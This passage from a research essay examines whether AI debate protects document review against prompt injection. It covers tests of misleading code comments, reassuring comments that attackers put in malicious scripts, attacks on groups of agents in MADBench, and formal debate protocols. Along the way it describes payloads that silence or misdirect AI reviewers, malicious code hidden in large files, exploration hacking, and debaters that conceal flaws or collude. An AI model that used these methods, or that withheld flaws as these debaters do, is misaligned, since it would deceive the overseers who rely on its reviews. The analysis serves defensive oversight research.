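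Eight models reviewed the programs, with 9,366 evaluations in the main experiment. Without comments, the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, found 89% to 96% of the flaws, and the three open models found 53% to 72%. The misleading comments changed these rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions on 30 of the programs, and they worked no better than simple ones.

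This result is the most encouraging for the honest debater because it concerns actual findings and recent models. Thornton suggests that AI code reviewers resist injections because they can check the code for a flaw, whereas the quality of a paper is a matter of opinion. An altered safety limit in a report would be more like a flaw in code if the reviewer can compare the limit with test results elsewhere in the document. Without that evidence, the reviewer has to rely more on the document's claims.

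The payloads also differed between the two kinds of experiment. Keuper and Torrielli used direct requests for a particular kind of review. Thornton's comments had to look plausible to human programmers and were mostly false claims about the code, which made them closer to deception than to hijacking. The better results for code could therefore come from the task, the payloads or both.

A result that is not statistically significant may not rule out an effect that matters. With 100 programs per model, a change of five points is hard to tell from chance. If comments made a model miss ten flaws it had found before and find five it had missed, Thornton's statistical test would give a p-value of about 0.30, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet for a reviewer that finds 95 flaws out of 100, a net loss of five would double the number it misses.

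Averages can also hide individual failures, which matter more than the average to a saboteur trying to protect one flaw. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) notes that Thornton's study reports 28 cases in which comments led a model to miss a flaw. The average can stay level if comments also help models catch other flaws, and some of the 28 may be ordinary variation between runs. In a separate test, a planted comment caused the code auditing tool RepoAudit to drop a real finding in one of three runs.

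Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not revise them in response to the models' answers. *ALIBI* found that attackers who adapt their text to the reviewer do much better than those who use fixed text. Thornton's result therefore applies to a careless or poorly informed attacker and offers little reassurance about a persistent one.

### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

Cloudflare (2026) studied payloads in code that real attackers had written. Cloudflare's Workers service lets customers run small programs on its network, and the company uses AI to look for abusive ones. In March 2026 its threat intelligence team noticed a surge in scripts for routing internet traffic through Workers. In one script, the attacker had included thousands of lines of repetitive comments in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless.

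The team first tried such comments on excerpts of about 1,500 words and found they mostly made the models more suspicious. It then ran a larger experiment on 100 whole scripts that its systems had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them used for phishing. It scattered between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments through each script, tested comments in five languages, and made 18,400 calls to seven AI models. Cloudflare does not name the models, but describes three as frontier models, the most capable kind, and four as cheaper and faster.

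Without added comments, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts. Detection was 53.3% when reassuring comments made up less than 1% of the file, 77.0% when they made up between 1% and 10%, and 98–99% when they exceeded 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can subtly push a model towards judging a script harmless, while a large number reveals the attack.

Only one of the seven models fits the first half of that description well, a cheaper model that detected 90% of the scripts without comments and 67% with 20 comments. Another cheaper model fell from 72% to 67%, and the other two cheaper models improved, from 65% to 75% and from 59% to 65%. Of the three frontier models, one stayed at 67% and the others rose slightly, from 61% to 64% and from 62% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, all three frontier models did better than with none, though some also returned garbled text or refusals.

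Frontier models were therefore harder to mislead, but they were not better detectors when there were no comments. The best detector in that condition was the cheaper model that later fell from 90% to 67%, and even then it matched the best frontier results. Its 90% may not mean much, however, because the experiment included no harmless scripts, so a model that called every script malicious would have scored 100%. The high detection rates in files full of comments have the same problem, since a model may have reacted to the strange comments without finding the malicious code. In a debate, such a reviewer might flag section 40 but have nothing to tell the judge about section 212.

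Cloudflare's own figures for file size suggest a different explanation for most of the drop to 53.3%:

| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

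Size affected detection far more than comments did. The models found nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 KB but fewer than a fifth of those over 3 MB. Large files are also more likely to fall into the group with less than 1% comments, because a script of several megabytes needs many more comments than a small one to reach 1%. That group will therefore contain a larger share of big files than the original 100 scripts did, and its detection rate will be lower even if comments have no effect.

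As a rough check, weighting each row of the table by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% without comments and 66.9% with 20, so adding 20 comments made no overall difference when the models read the same scripts. The 67 scripts of up to 3 MB had an average detection rate of about 91% without comments. Files over 3 MB make up 33% of the scripts. If they supplied 51% of the verdicts in the low-comment group, that group's detection rate would be about 53% even if comments had no effect.

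Cloudflare does not publish the mix of file sizes in that group, so the calculation shows only that size could explain the drop. Size probably also explains most of the 98–99% at the other end, since files where comments make up more than a quarter of the text must be mainly small, and the models detected small files well anyway.

Comments may still have a smaller effect. In files over 3 MB, detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3% with 20 comments, while in files under 100 KB it rose from 94.1% to 99.0%. Reassuring text may do more harm when the problem is already hard to find. But the result comes from 33 large files, and a program inserted the comments at random. Cloudflare notes that an attacker's own comments may be subtler.

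One hundred scripts and seven models should give at most 700 verdicts without comments, but Cloudflare counts 789. The combined figures may include repeated runs or an eighth model. The discrepancy doesn't much affect the comparison between small and large files, but it is another reason to treat the percentages as approximate.

### Missing a flaw without any payload

Cloudflare regards the effect of script size as its most important finding. An attacker may not need to persuade the AI of anything if a few malicious lines are surrounded by a large amount of harmless code. Most of the large scripts contained software libraries that other programmers had written for legitimate purposes.

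Length can defeat a reviewer in two ways. First, the model may not receive the whole file. The models in Cloudflare's test could take in between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so files over 3 MB were too long for all of them. Cloudflare cut these files to fit, and the missing part may have contained some of the malicious code. Second, the model may receive the flaw but fail to pick it out from everything around it. Cloudflare reports that this happened even when the whole script fitted, but the 17.6% detection rate does not show how much each problem contributed.

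An operator can tell whether a document is too long for the model by comparing its length with the model's limit. A model that can take in only the first 200 sections of a report cannot flag section 212. If the document fits, the operator has to test the model on documents of similar length with known flaws, because results from short texts may be misleading. A 3 MB file is roughly a hundred times as long as the stories in Michael and colleagues' debates.

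Some flaws are also hard to find in a short text. Thornton found that models regularly missed certain kinds of flaws whatever the code comments said, including errors that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order and errors in complicated rules about who may do what. He considers these flaws a greater threat to AI code review than misleading comments.

The running example assumes that an undisturbed reader finds the flaw with probability 0.9. Thornton's commercial models achieved about that rate on short programs, but it may be much too high for a report of 300 sections. Suppose the reader finds the flaw with probability 0.18, as in Cloudflare's largest files, and the payload still silences one reader in five. Over 100 reviews, the payload would then raise the number of misses from 82 to about 86, compared with a rise from 10 to 28 in the running example.

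The payload therefore adds 18 misses for the good reader and about four for the poor one. An operator who measured only these added misses would conclude that the poor reader was safer, although it misses the sabotage three times as often under attack. Any test of a reviewer for long documents needs to report how many flaws the reviewer finds without a payload and how many more it misses with one.

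## What the opposing debater will and will not correct

The opposing debater in a judged debate reads the same document as the reviewer, but it may not correct everything a hijacked reviewer gets wrong. It wins when the judge rejects the honest debater's case, so it has a reason to correct some errors and leave others alone.

### Payoffs in the running example

Suppose the honest debater argues that the report contains sabotage and the opposing debater argues that it doesn't. The judge decides for the honest debater if it finds at least one flag convincing, and for the opposing debater otherwise. The opposing debater knows that section 212 contains the altered safety limit and that section 90 is harmless. The table shows the opposing debater's chance of winning. The percentages are made up, and the argument depends only on which are larger.

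| What the honest debater does | Opponent disputes the flag | Opponent says nothing | Opponent tells the judge about section 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags section 212 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Flags section 90 (misdirected) | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Flags nothing (silenced) | No flag to dispute | 100% | 0% |

If the honest debater flags section 212, the opponent's best option is to dispute the flag, though this will usually fail because the judge can open the section. If a payload has misdirected the honest debater to section 90, a rebuttal raises the opponent's chance of winning from 60% to 95%. The opponent can quote section 90, explain why nothing in it is unusual and invite the judge to check.

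If a payload has silenced the honest debater, the opponent will not mention section 212, because doing so would turn a certain win into a certain loss.

Misdirection leaves section 90 falsely flagged and section 212 unflagged, and the opponent corrects only the false flag. The judge can read three sections and uses one of those reads on section 90. If it picks the other two at random from the remaining 299, it has a 0.7% chance of reading section 212, slightly worse than its 1% chance without any debate. The rebuttal can also make the final verdict worse, because a judge who sees the flag refuted will probably conclude that the report is sound, while one who believed the flag would at least conclude, correctly, that someone had tampered with the report.

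The opposing debater corrects false claims but does not supply missing ones. When the payload silenced the reader in 20 of 100 reviews, section 212 went unreported in 28. If the payload misdirected the reader in those 20 reviews instead, the opposing debater would refute 19 of the 20 false flags, at the rate in the table, but section 212 would still go unreported in 28.

Even the correction of false claims has less experimental support than one might expect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), AI debaters argued over short stories that the judge could not read. In a comparison condition, two AIs argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge read both. Judges were right 75% of the time in that condition and 77% of the time after debates. They were as accurate after one-round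 debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-round debates. Either the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge gained little from reading the rebuttals.

The debaters in that experiment were small models with 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. A judge who can open section 90 can also check what it says, which the judges of those stories could not do.

### When the opponent does report a flaw

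The table assumes that the opposing debater wins whenever the judge finds no sabotage. The original rules of debate don't require this. Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, allow them to give the same one, and suggest telling the judge to reward whichever makes the most useful true statement. Under that rule, if the reviewer is silenced, its opponent can win by reporting section 212. The asymmetry therefore comes from rewarding one side for defending the document. Rewarding both sides for finding flaws would remove the opponent's reason to keep quiet, but each would then have a reason to flag anything that looked remotely suspicious, and neither would have a consistent reason to defend a sound document.

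An opponent defending the document may reveal an injection while rebutting a false flag. If text in section 40 caused the reviewer to wrongly flag section 90, the opponent can quote that text to explain the error and help discredit the reviewer. The judge then learns that someone has planted instructions in the report, which is a good reason to distrust the rest of it. If the injection silenced the reviewer instead, the opponent would conceal it, because quoting it would gain the opponent nothing and could hurt its case.

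An operator might require a verdict on every section, but this helps only if someone in the debate gains from proving a false verdict wrong. Under this rule, a silenced reviewer would have to state that section 212 is sound instead of just omitting the flag. That statement is false and can be refuted, but the opponent is also arguing that the report is sound, so it won't challenge it.

Some misleading reviews contain no false claims. If the reviewer flags only a real formatting error in section 17, the opponent can call it trivial but cannot refute it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a related weakness mathematically. It shows that a debater can win with accurate statements while choosing them to serve a second aim, because many different sets of true statements lead to the same verdict. In the paper's model, the debater chooses reports that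 also carry information about a matter outside the debate. Even if each round reveals little, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper does not discuss prompt injection, but a payload could supply the second aim.

### Assigned and chosen roles

In most debate experiments, the researchers tell each debater which answer to defend. For document review, this would mean assigning one debater to argue that the report contains sabotage, whatever it has found. If that debater calls the report clean or says nothing, the operator can see that it failed to do its job and can send the report to another reader. But when the report is clean, the debater has to make a false case.

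If the reviewer can choose whether to flag an injection, a flag is stronger evidence that there is one. But silence is weaker evidence that the report is clean, because the reviewer would also raise no flag if an injection had succeeded.

An invented example shows how much the judge can infer. An operator receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain both sabotage and a payload and 900 contain neither. As before, the payload works on 20 of the 100 reviewers, and another 8 overlook the flaw on their own. Assume that a reviewer who can choose whether to flag a report never flags a clean one, while an accuser always alleges a flaw unless a payload stops it. Assume too that the judge opens the flagged section and judges it correctly.

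| Arrangement | What the judge sees | Sabotaged reports | Clean reports | Share sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer chooses | Correct flag | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| | No flag | 28 | 900 | 3.0% |
| Assigned accuser, payload silences it | Correct flag | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| | No case at all | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| | Flag on a harmless section | 8 | 900 | 0.9% |
| Assigned accuser, payload misdirects it | Correct flag | 72 | 0 | 100% |
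| | Flag on a harmless section | 28 | 900 | 3.0% |

Assigning the role of accuser exposes all 20 silenced reviewers, because an accuser that makes no case stands out. It does not help against a payload that leads the accuser to attack a harmless section instead, because the accuser still appears to do its job. The judge is then left with the same 3% chance of sabotage as if a reviewer free to choose whether to accuse had said nothing. The judge must also examine 900 false accusations, which may not be possible if time is short.

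Kenton and colleagues tested a mixture of the two, called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it chooses, and its opponent must defend the other answer. They compared this with a single adviser that also chooses its answer but argues unopposed. Judges noticed a wrong choice much more often in the debate, but they did somewhat worse there when the AI had chosen correctly, because they also heard a case for the wrong answer. The AI chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, and on those tasks judges were more accurate overall with the single adviser.

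Open debate is attractive for a suspect report. If a payload persuades the protagonist to call the report clean, the opponent must argue that it isn't. The opponent now wins by finding section 212, so the payoffs that rewarded its silence reward it for flagging the section instead. Open debate also did better when the protagonist chose wrongly, which happened 12% of the time in these tests and would happen more often under attack.

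It is uncertain how far this result applies here. For the comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused debates with assigned answers and treated the debater whose side matched the model's own answer as the protagonist. Both answers were given from the start, so no debater had to find a problem that nobody had mentioned. They leave debates in which both debaters choose their answers freely to future work. In such debates, both debaters might call a sabotaged report clean, and the judge would have only their agreement to rely on.

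### When both debaters are the same model

When both debaters run on the same model, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, each copy reads section 40, so a single injection could influence either debater or both, and its effect depends on which it influences.

A payload meant to make its reader call the report sound has little effect on the opponent, whose job is already to argue that, but it removes the reviewer's flag. A payload meant to make its reader break off or refuse can harm either side. If it stops only the opponent, nobody answers the reviewer's flag on section 212, and the judge will probably accept it. A payload that provokes false flags might lead the opponent to concede problems in sections it should defend. A crude payload can therefore hurt the side defending the sabotaged report, but an attacker who understood the debate would aim for one that affects only the reviewer.

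Open debate loses much of its advantage here. A payload that persuades the protagonist that the report is clean may also keep the other copy from raising the real flag, even though that copy now has a strong incentive to raise it. However, the copies receive different instructions, and a copy told to accuse may be harder to silence than one asked for a neutral assessment, though the only support for this in the peer-review work is Lin's informal test.

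*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) lists as a limitation of its debate experiments the assumption that both sides will "faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". Engels and colleagues worry that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge. An injected instruction that works on both copies of the model could have the same result without either copy intending to deceive, because both would be following it.

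One variant of debate gives each side access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Irving and colleagues suggest this would make it easy for an opponent to discover deliberate lies. It might also let the opponent see that the reviewer noticed the altered limit and then dropped the flag, but an opponent rewarded for defending the report would have no reason to tell the judge.

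### What the formal results promise

Theorists have proved that several forms of debate lead a weak judge to correct answers, roughly by showing that the side defending the truth has a winning strategy. The proofs already allow the other side to do anything, so the guarantee still holds if a prompt injection hijacks that side. It no longer applies if the injection hijacks the side defending the truth, because the proofs depend on that side playing its winning strategy.

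Irving and colleagues show that a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems, if both debaters play optimally. When someone has called a sabotaged report clean, optimal play includes the reply "section 212". The theorem proves that such a reply exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a debater will give it.

An informal game in the same paper shows how much debate depends on interpreting silence correctly. Two players, Alice and Bob, see a picture of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it must decide which it is. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice makes a false claim about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so by not revealing it he admits that the claim is true. The judge can infer this only if Bob is trying to win. If a silenced reviewer failed to object to the claim that section 212 is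 sound, its silence would look like the same admission but give the judge no information about section 212.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, addressed a practical weakness in the first result, which assumed that the honest side could carry out an enormous computation. In their protocols the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps (polynomial in the size of the problem), even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. Holland and colleagues restate one of these protocols step by step:

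1. Alice claims that a long computation, which may include human judgements, would probably answer yes.
2. For each step of the computation, she states how likely a particular result is.
3. Bob either lets the step pass or stops the debate and objects.
4. If he objects, the judge checks only the disputed step by sampling it repeatedly, and decides against Alice if her figure is too far off.
5. If Bob never objects, Alice wins.

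In a document review, Alice would defend the claim that the report is clean, and Bob, the honest debater, would object by raising a flag. If a payload suppresses the flag, then under the last rule the judge checks nothing and Alice wins. The protocol protects Bob from an opponent with far more computing power, but not from text that stops him from objecting.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Section 212 is a different problem because an undisturbed reader usually finds the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits of prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds on average over a range of questions,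 and the strategy that defeats a dishonest debater may depend on what that debater does.

A low average error rate is weak protection against someone who chooses the document. If 1% of documents contained a payload, a 1% error rate could mean failure on every one of those documents. Zhang and colleagues detected hidden text in about 1% of résumés.

Li and colleagues propose a protocol that removes both limits. It works for each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and states which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. Otherwise he picks one at random according to a fixed rule, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a human can check.

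How well this works depends on a number, ρ, which is higher when fewer errors could overturn Alice's conclusion. If her conclusion is false, each smaller claim Bob picks is false with probability at least 1/ρ. Suppose Alice concludes that most papers in a field support a finding, because she counts two thirds of them as supporting it. If the finding lacks majority support, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as supporting it, so ρ is 4. If her conclusion instead requires every one of n claims to be true, a single false one overturns it, and ρ is n.

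Li and colleagues do not apply this to document review, but the calculation is simple. The claim that all 300 sections are sound has a ρ of 300, so a random pick finds section 212 with probability 1/300. Three picks find it about 1% of the time, no better than if the judge chose sections at random. The claim that the report is sabotaged because of section 212 depends on that section alone, so it has a ρ of 1. The judge can test that accusation by reading one section, but confirming that the whole report is sound requires checking all 300. The asymmetry between false and missing flags therefore comes partly from the question itself, regardless of what the debaters are rewarded for.

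They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which can be asked questions but not examined from inside. By their formula, a checker that is right 90% of the time about the 300 sections needs at least 240 such judgements, counting both Bob's and the judge's. An honest debater standing in for human judgement would therefore have to assess most of the report, and would probably read section 40.

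The new protocol does have one advantage against injection. Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's claims are false, only how her conclusion depends on them. An ordinary program that never reads the report could make his random picks, and a payload could not influence it. Random picks are slower than a reviewer that searches for the flaw and can lead the judge straight to section 212, but searching exposes that reviewer to the payload.

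### Assumptions behind a safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examine what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. The sketch, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a structured argument that an AI doing research inside a company will not sabotage it. The argument depends on four claims: training has taught the AI to play the debate game well, playing well means being right nearly all the time, the error rate stays low during use, and the remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm.

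Their plan includes a document review much like the running example. The AI works in an isolated data centre and sends out a research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The company runs several debates and uses the paper only if it passes all of them, so one correct flag that the judge accepts is enough to stop a bad paper. But the AI that wrote the paper could be trying to get it passed, the checker is a version of the same model, and any payload would be present in every debate. Buhl and colleagues do not discuss payloads, though they warn that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

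The sketch assumes that each error is tolerable and that serious damage would take many of them. Under that assumption, a low average error rate is useful, and continued training can correct problems before they accumulate. But a single altered safety limit could do serious damage. Buhl and colleagues say that in such high-stakes settings, the argument that errors are tolerable fails by definition. They say the argument that the error rate stays low during use also fails, because continued training would come too late.

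Another assumption concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce it. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument that it would prefer humans not to learn about. A silenced reviewer also forgoes a reward, but it does so because of text in the document, not to protect itself from training. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing for exploration hacking by holding the suspected debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it was not exploration hacking. To look for silencing, developers could instead hold the defender fixed and train the accuser further on documents that contain payloads. If the accuser began to win much more often, it had probably been leaving real flaws unreported. This variant is untested, and Buhl and colleagues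 say they do not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

### Would training teach debaters to resist?

The best reply to this argument is that the formal results describe debaters at the end of training, and training should remove the weakness. A debater that follows a payload to section 90 makes a false claim, its opponent refutes it, and it loses. An accuser that falls silent also loses. If some training documents contain payloads, obeying them will lose debates, so training should weaken the habit without anyone having to label the payloads.

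Arnesen and colleagues give this reply some support. They rewarded each debater according to the judge's confidence in its side and never told it which answer was correct. The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than the earlier version did, and judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. AIs trained without an opponent to persuade a judge quoted less and repeated themselves more, and judges' accuracy did not improve. Competition can therefore teach debaters useful habits that nobody specified.

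However, in those experiments each debater had to argue for an assigned answer. When debaters may call a document clean, the opponent can instead be rewarded for staying silent about a flaw. Suppose the payload silences the reviewer and the opponent says nothing about section 212. The judge becomes confident that the report is sound, and the opponent wins. If both debaters are copies of one model, training rewards that model for concealing the flaw when it plays the opponent. The reviewer loses, but it would also have lost on a clean report, so the loss isn't evidence that it missed something. If both debaters were free to choose and both called the report clean, neither would lose for being wrong.

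Training can reward a debater for resisting a payload only if the debater sometimes resists it. Arnesen and colleagues' method generates two versions of a speech for the same side and teaches the model to prefer the one that leaves the judge more confident. If a payload silences an accuser 20% of the time, 32% of these pairs will contain one silenced speech and one unaffected speech, and the model can learn from the difference. If the payload works 99% of the time, only about 2% of pairs will. Training therefore has few chances to teach resistance to the most effective payloads.

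Debaters may also forget how to point out payloads if payloads become rare in training. Irving and colleagues describe a similar possible cycle, in which both agents become honest and forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any. When one starts lying again, the other loses for a while. Debaters will meet payloads in use that differ from those they trained on. Irving and colleagues say that debate "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues" and expect to need other methods alongside it.

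If neither debater reports a real flaw, the judge has no reason to change the verdict, so training does not correct the omission. An operator can create an incentive to report flaws by planting some in known locations and penalizing the reviewer if it omits them.

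## Experiments in which debating agents are compromised

Most experiments on compromised agents use consensus debate, where a vote or another AI combines the agents' revised answers. In judged debate, each side defends the same position throughout. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for example, two AIs accuse different suspects from a detective story, and a judge who has not read the story decides which one is guilty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters' instructions forbid them to concede.

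This limits what we can learn about document review from consensus experiments. How often one agent talks another out of a correct answer matters little in a judged debate, because the honest debater isn't supposed to adopt its opponent's view. Other results apply better to debate. Consensus agents first read the material alone, as debaters do, so the experiments show what happens when a payload reaches several readers. In some of them, a separate AI then decides from the agents' reports, much as a judge does. But nearly all the consensus experiments count wrong answers, so they test misdirection more than silencing.

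### One adversary in a group

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with a compromised debating agent. Three agents discussed questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law for three rounds and settled each answer by majority vote. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer, with a reminder after every round not to give way. This lowered accuracy by 10% to almost 40%, and adding agents or rounds did little to reduce the loss.

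The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the model. Between the first and last rounds, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points in groups running GPT-3.5. In groups running GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, it changed by between −6 and +9 points, and the adversary's answer lost support as the discussion went on.

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether an honest agent from another model family protects a group that already contains an adversary. They counted how often, on mathematics problems that every honest agent solved at first, at least one of those agents ended up with a wrong answer. In a group of three Llama 3.1 70B agents, this happened on 14% of the problems when all three were honest and 31% when one was an adversary. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two remaining honest agents, the figure fell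 to 6%.

Part of that improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b's skill rather than its different model family. Without any adversary, adding it raised the honest agents' final accuracy from 42% to 71%, so it was probably much better at the problems than the Llama agents. With GPT-4.1 agents, which were harder to sway, the same replacement lowered the figure from 9.1% to 5.4%.

In both studies, the adversary is an agent with malicious instructions, and the other agents see only its arguments. A prompt injection in a document under review, by contrast, can reach every debater directly.

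### MADBench and the amplification factor

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on a group of agents with the same attacks on a single agent, including attacks that arrive through files and retrieved documents. The group has five debating agents and an orchestrator, an AI that hands out the task. Each debating agent proposes an answer with its reasons and evidence, reads the other four responses and revises its own once. The orchestrator then combines the final responses and decides. Only the orchestrator can change files or carry out actions such as payments.

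The benchmark, released in September 2026, has 356 tasks: 100 factual questions, 100 questions that need several steps of reasoning, 56 office, travel and banking tasks in a simulated workspace, and 100 harmful requests. Combining the tasks with different attacks gives 3,958 test cases. Unless stated otherwise, every agent runs GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Liu and colleagues summarize each comparison in an amplification factor:

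amplification factor = attack's effect on the group ÷ attack's effect on a single agent

A factor below one means that the group reduces the attack's effect, and a factor above one means that the group amplifies it. The effect on accuracy is the share of tasks that the system gets right without the attack but wrong with it. Liu and colleagues calculate similar factors for unauthorized actions, meaning reads or writes that the task does not allow, and for the number of tokens the system uses.

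The table gives some of the results. The single-agent figures are calculated here from the published group figures and factors.

| Where the payload was | Effect measured | Single agent | Group of five | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents of three agents | Correct answers lost | about 82% | 60% | 0.74 |
| Description of a tool | Correct answers lost | about 56% | 49% | 0.87 |
| Shared workspace file | Successful tasks lost | about 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
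| Shared workspace file, asking for a read | Tasks with an unauthorized action | about 50% | 96% | 1.93 |
| Shared workspace file, asking for a write | Tasks with an unauthorized action | about 64% | 79% | 1.22 |

These factors do not measure the total damage. The group reduced the effect of the attack on retrieved documents, with a factor of 0.74, but still lost 60% of its correct answers. The factor of 1.05 looks small because the attack ruined about 95% of the single agent's successful tasks, so the factor could not have been higher even if the group had failed completely.

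Liu and colleagues tested payloads with four different aims in the shared file and measured accuracy, unauthorized actions and cost for each. The group of agents amplified the attack in all of these 12 comparisons except one, the cost of payloads meant to trigger an unauthorized write.

Some of the other factors mean little. Several are based on one or two tasks, and Liu and colleagues dismiss two of them as noise. On factual questions, some factors for unauthorized actions are infinite because the single agent took none. At least some of the group's unauthorized actions were trivial. In two logged runs, the orchestrator saved its answer or analysis to a file nobody had requested.

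### Why one attack faded and another spread

Liu and colleagues describe one case of each kind. In the first, the question was which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The correct answer was John Clauser. The attackers had poisoned the databases of three of the five agents with invented documents that named John Clarke. Those three agents answered Clarke, the two with clean databases answered Clauser, and no agent changed its answer during the debate. The orchestrator chose Clauser because it found no reliable source for the other claim. By contrast, a single agent with the poisoned documents answered Clarke.

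The group got the answer right because two of its members had read clean material and the orchestrator weighed evidence instead of counting votes, not because the agents persuaded one another. The single agent had no clean material to compare with. Some of the absorption therefore probably comes from the group having better information, and an operator could not expect the same benefit if every reader received the poisoned text.

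In the second case, the task was to read a file and update an address in a bank account. That file contained a payload with an instruction to read a second file, an ordinary bill for 98.70 that the attacker had not touched. At first, two of the five agents recommended paying the bill, one thought it might be relevant, and the other two saw no reason to act on it. After reading one another's responses, all five recommended the payment, and the orchestrator made it. An agent working alone read the same two files and changed only the address.

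This case shows how a consensus debate can lead a divided group to agree unanimously on the wrong action. It is weaker evidence that a single agent is safer, because two of the five agents wanted to pay before any debate, and a single agent might well do the same on another run. It also provides little evidence about judged debate, where an opponent with a reason to object would keep the judge aware of the disagreement.

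### Which condition resembles a document under review

The shared workspace file is more like a document under review than the poisoned databases are, because every agent can encounter the same payload and none has a clean copy. If sharing alone determined the outcome, the result would suggest that document review is vulnerable too.

But the two conditions also differ in their tasks. The poisoned-database condition used factual questions, each with one answer that the orchestrator can check against the reported evidence. The shared-file condition used workspace tasks, in which agents propose actions and a single unauthorized action counts as a failure. A larger group makes more proposals, so it could do worse on this measure even if no member influenced another. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the shared payload or the different task caused the amplification.

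In the attack through a tool's description, the payload probably reached all five agents, because they share one catalogue of tools. Yet on factual questions the group lost slightly fewer correct answers than a single agent did (a factor of 0.87). This hints that sharing a payload does not always lead to amplification. Poisoning the databases of all five agents and asking the same factual questions would be a cleaner test, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

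Reviewing a report shares features with both kinds of task. The judge can check whether section 212 contains an altered limit, which is a factual question. But opening section 212 and raising a flag are actions, and if a payload prevents them, the judge has no evidence to weigh.

### When most of the group is compromised

Liu and colleagues also replaced the instructions of up to three of the five agents. This goes further than putting a payload in a document, which the agent reading it may ignore. When the compromised agents all argued for the same wrong answer, the group lost 15% of its correct answers with one compromised agent, 17% with two and 28% with three. When three compromised agents each chose their own wrong answer, the group lost only 11%. Holding two or three rounds of debate instead of one made no clear difference.

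Newer models did much better. The orchestrator and all five agents ran the same model in each test, with three agents colluding:

| Model | Correct answers lost | Counts that fit the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.30% | 15 of 53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.90% | 4 of 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.28% | 2 of 61 |

The counts are inferred from the percentages and the 100 questions in the test. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only a couple of questions. Liu and colleagues did not publish amplification factors for the newer models, so the results for poisoned documents and shared files may be out of date.

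It is also unclear which part of the group improved. Engels and colleagues found that generally more capable judges were more accurate in ordinary two-sided debates, which suggests that a better orchestrator could account for some of the gain. This matters for document review because the judge may be the weakest participant.

At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with a correct answer switched to a wrong one in any of these tests. So the GPT-4o group lost 28% of its correct answers mainly because of the orchestrator's decision, not because honest agents were persuaded.

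That low figure may leave out a failure closer to silencing. In one logged run, the agents were asked which film tops the all-time box office, and three colluding agents answered *Avengers: Endgame*. Both honest agents began with the correct answer, *Avatar*, but after the debate one called the evidence inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. They had stopped defending the right answer without adopting the wrong one, and the orchestrator followed the three who agreed. If an honest debater backed away from its flag on section 212 in the same way, the judge would have little reason to open that section.

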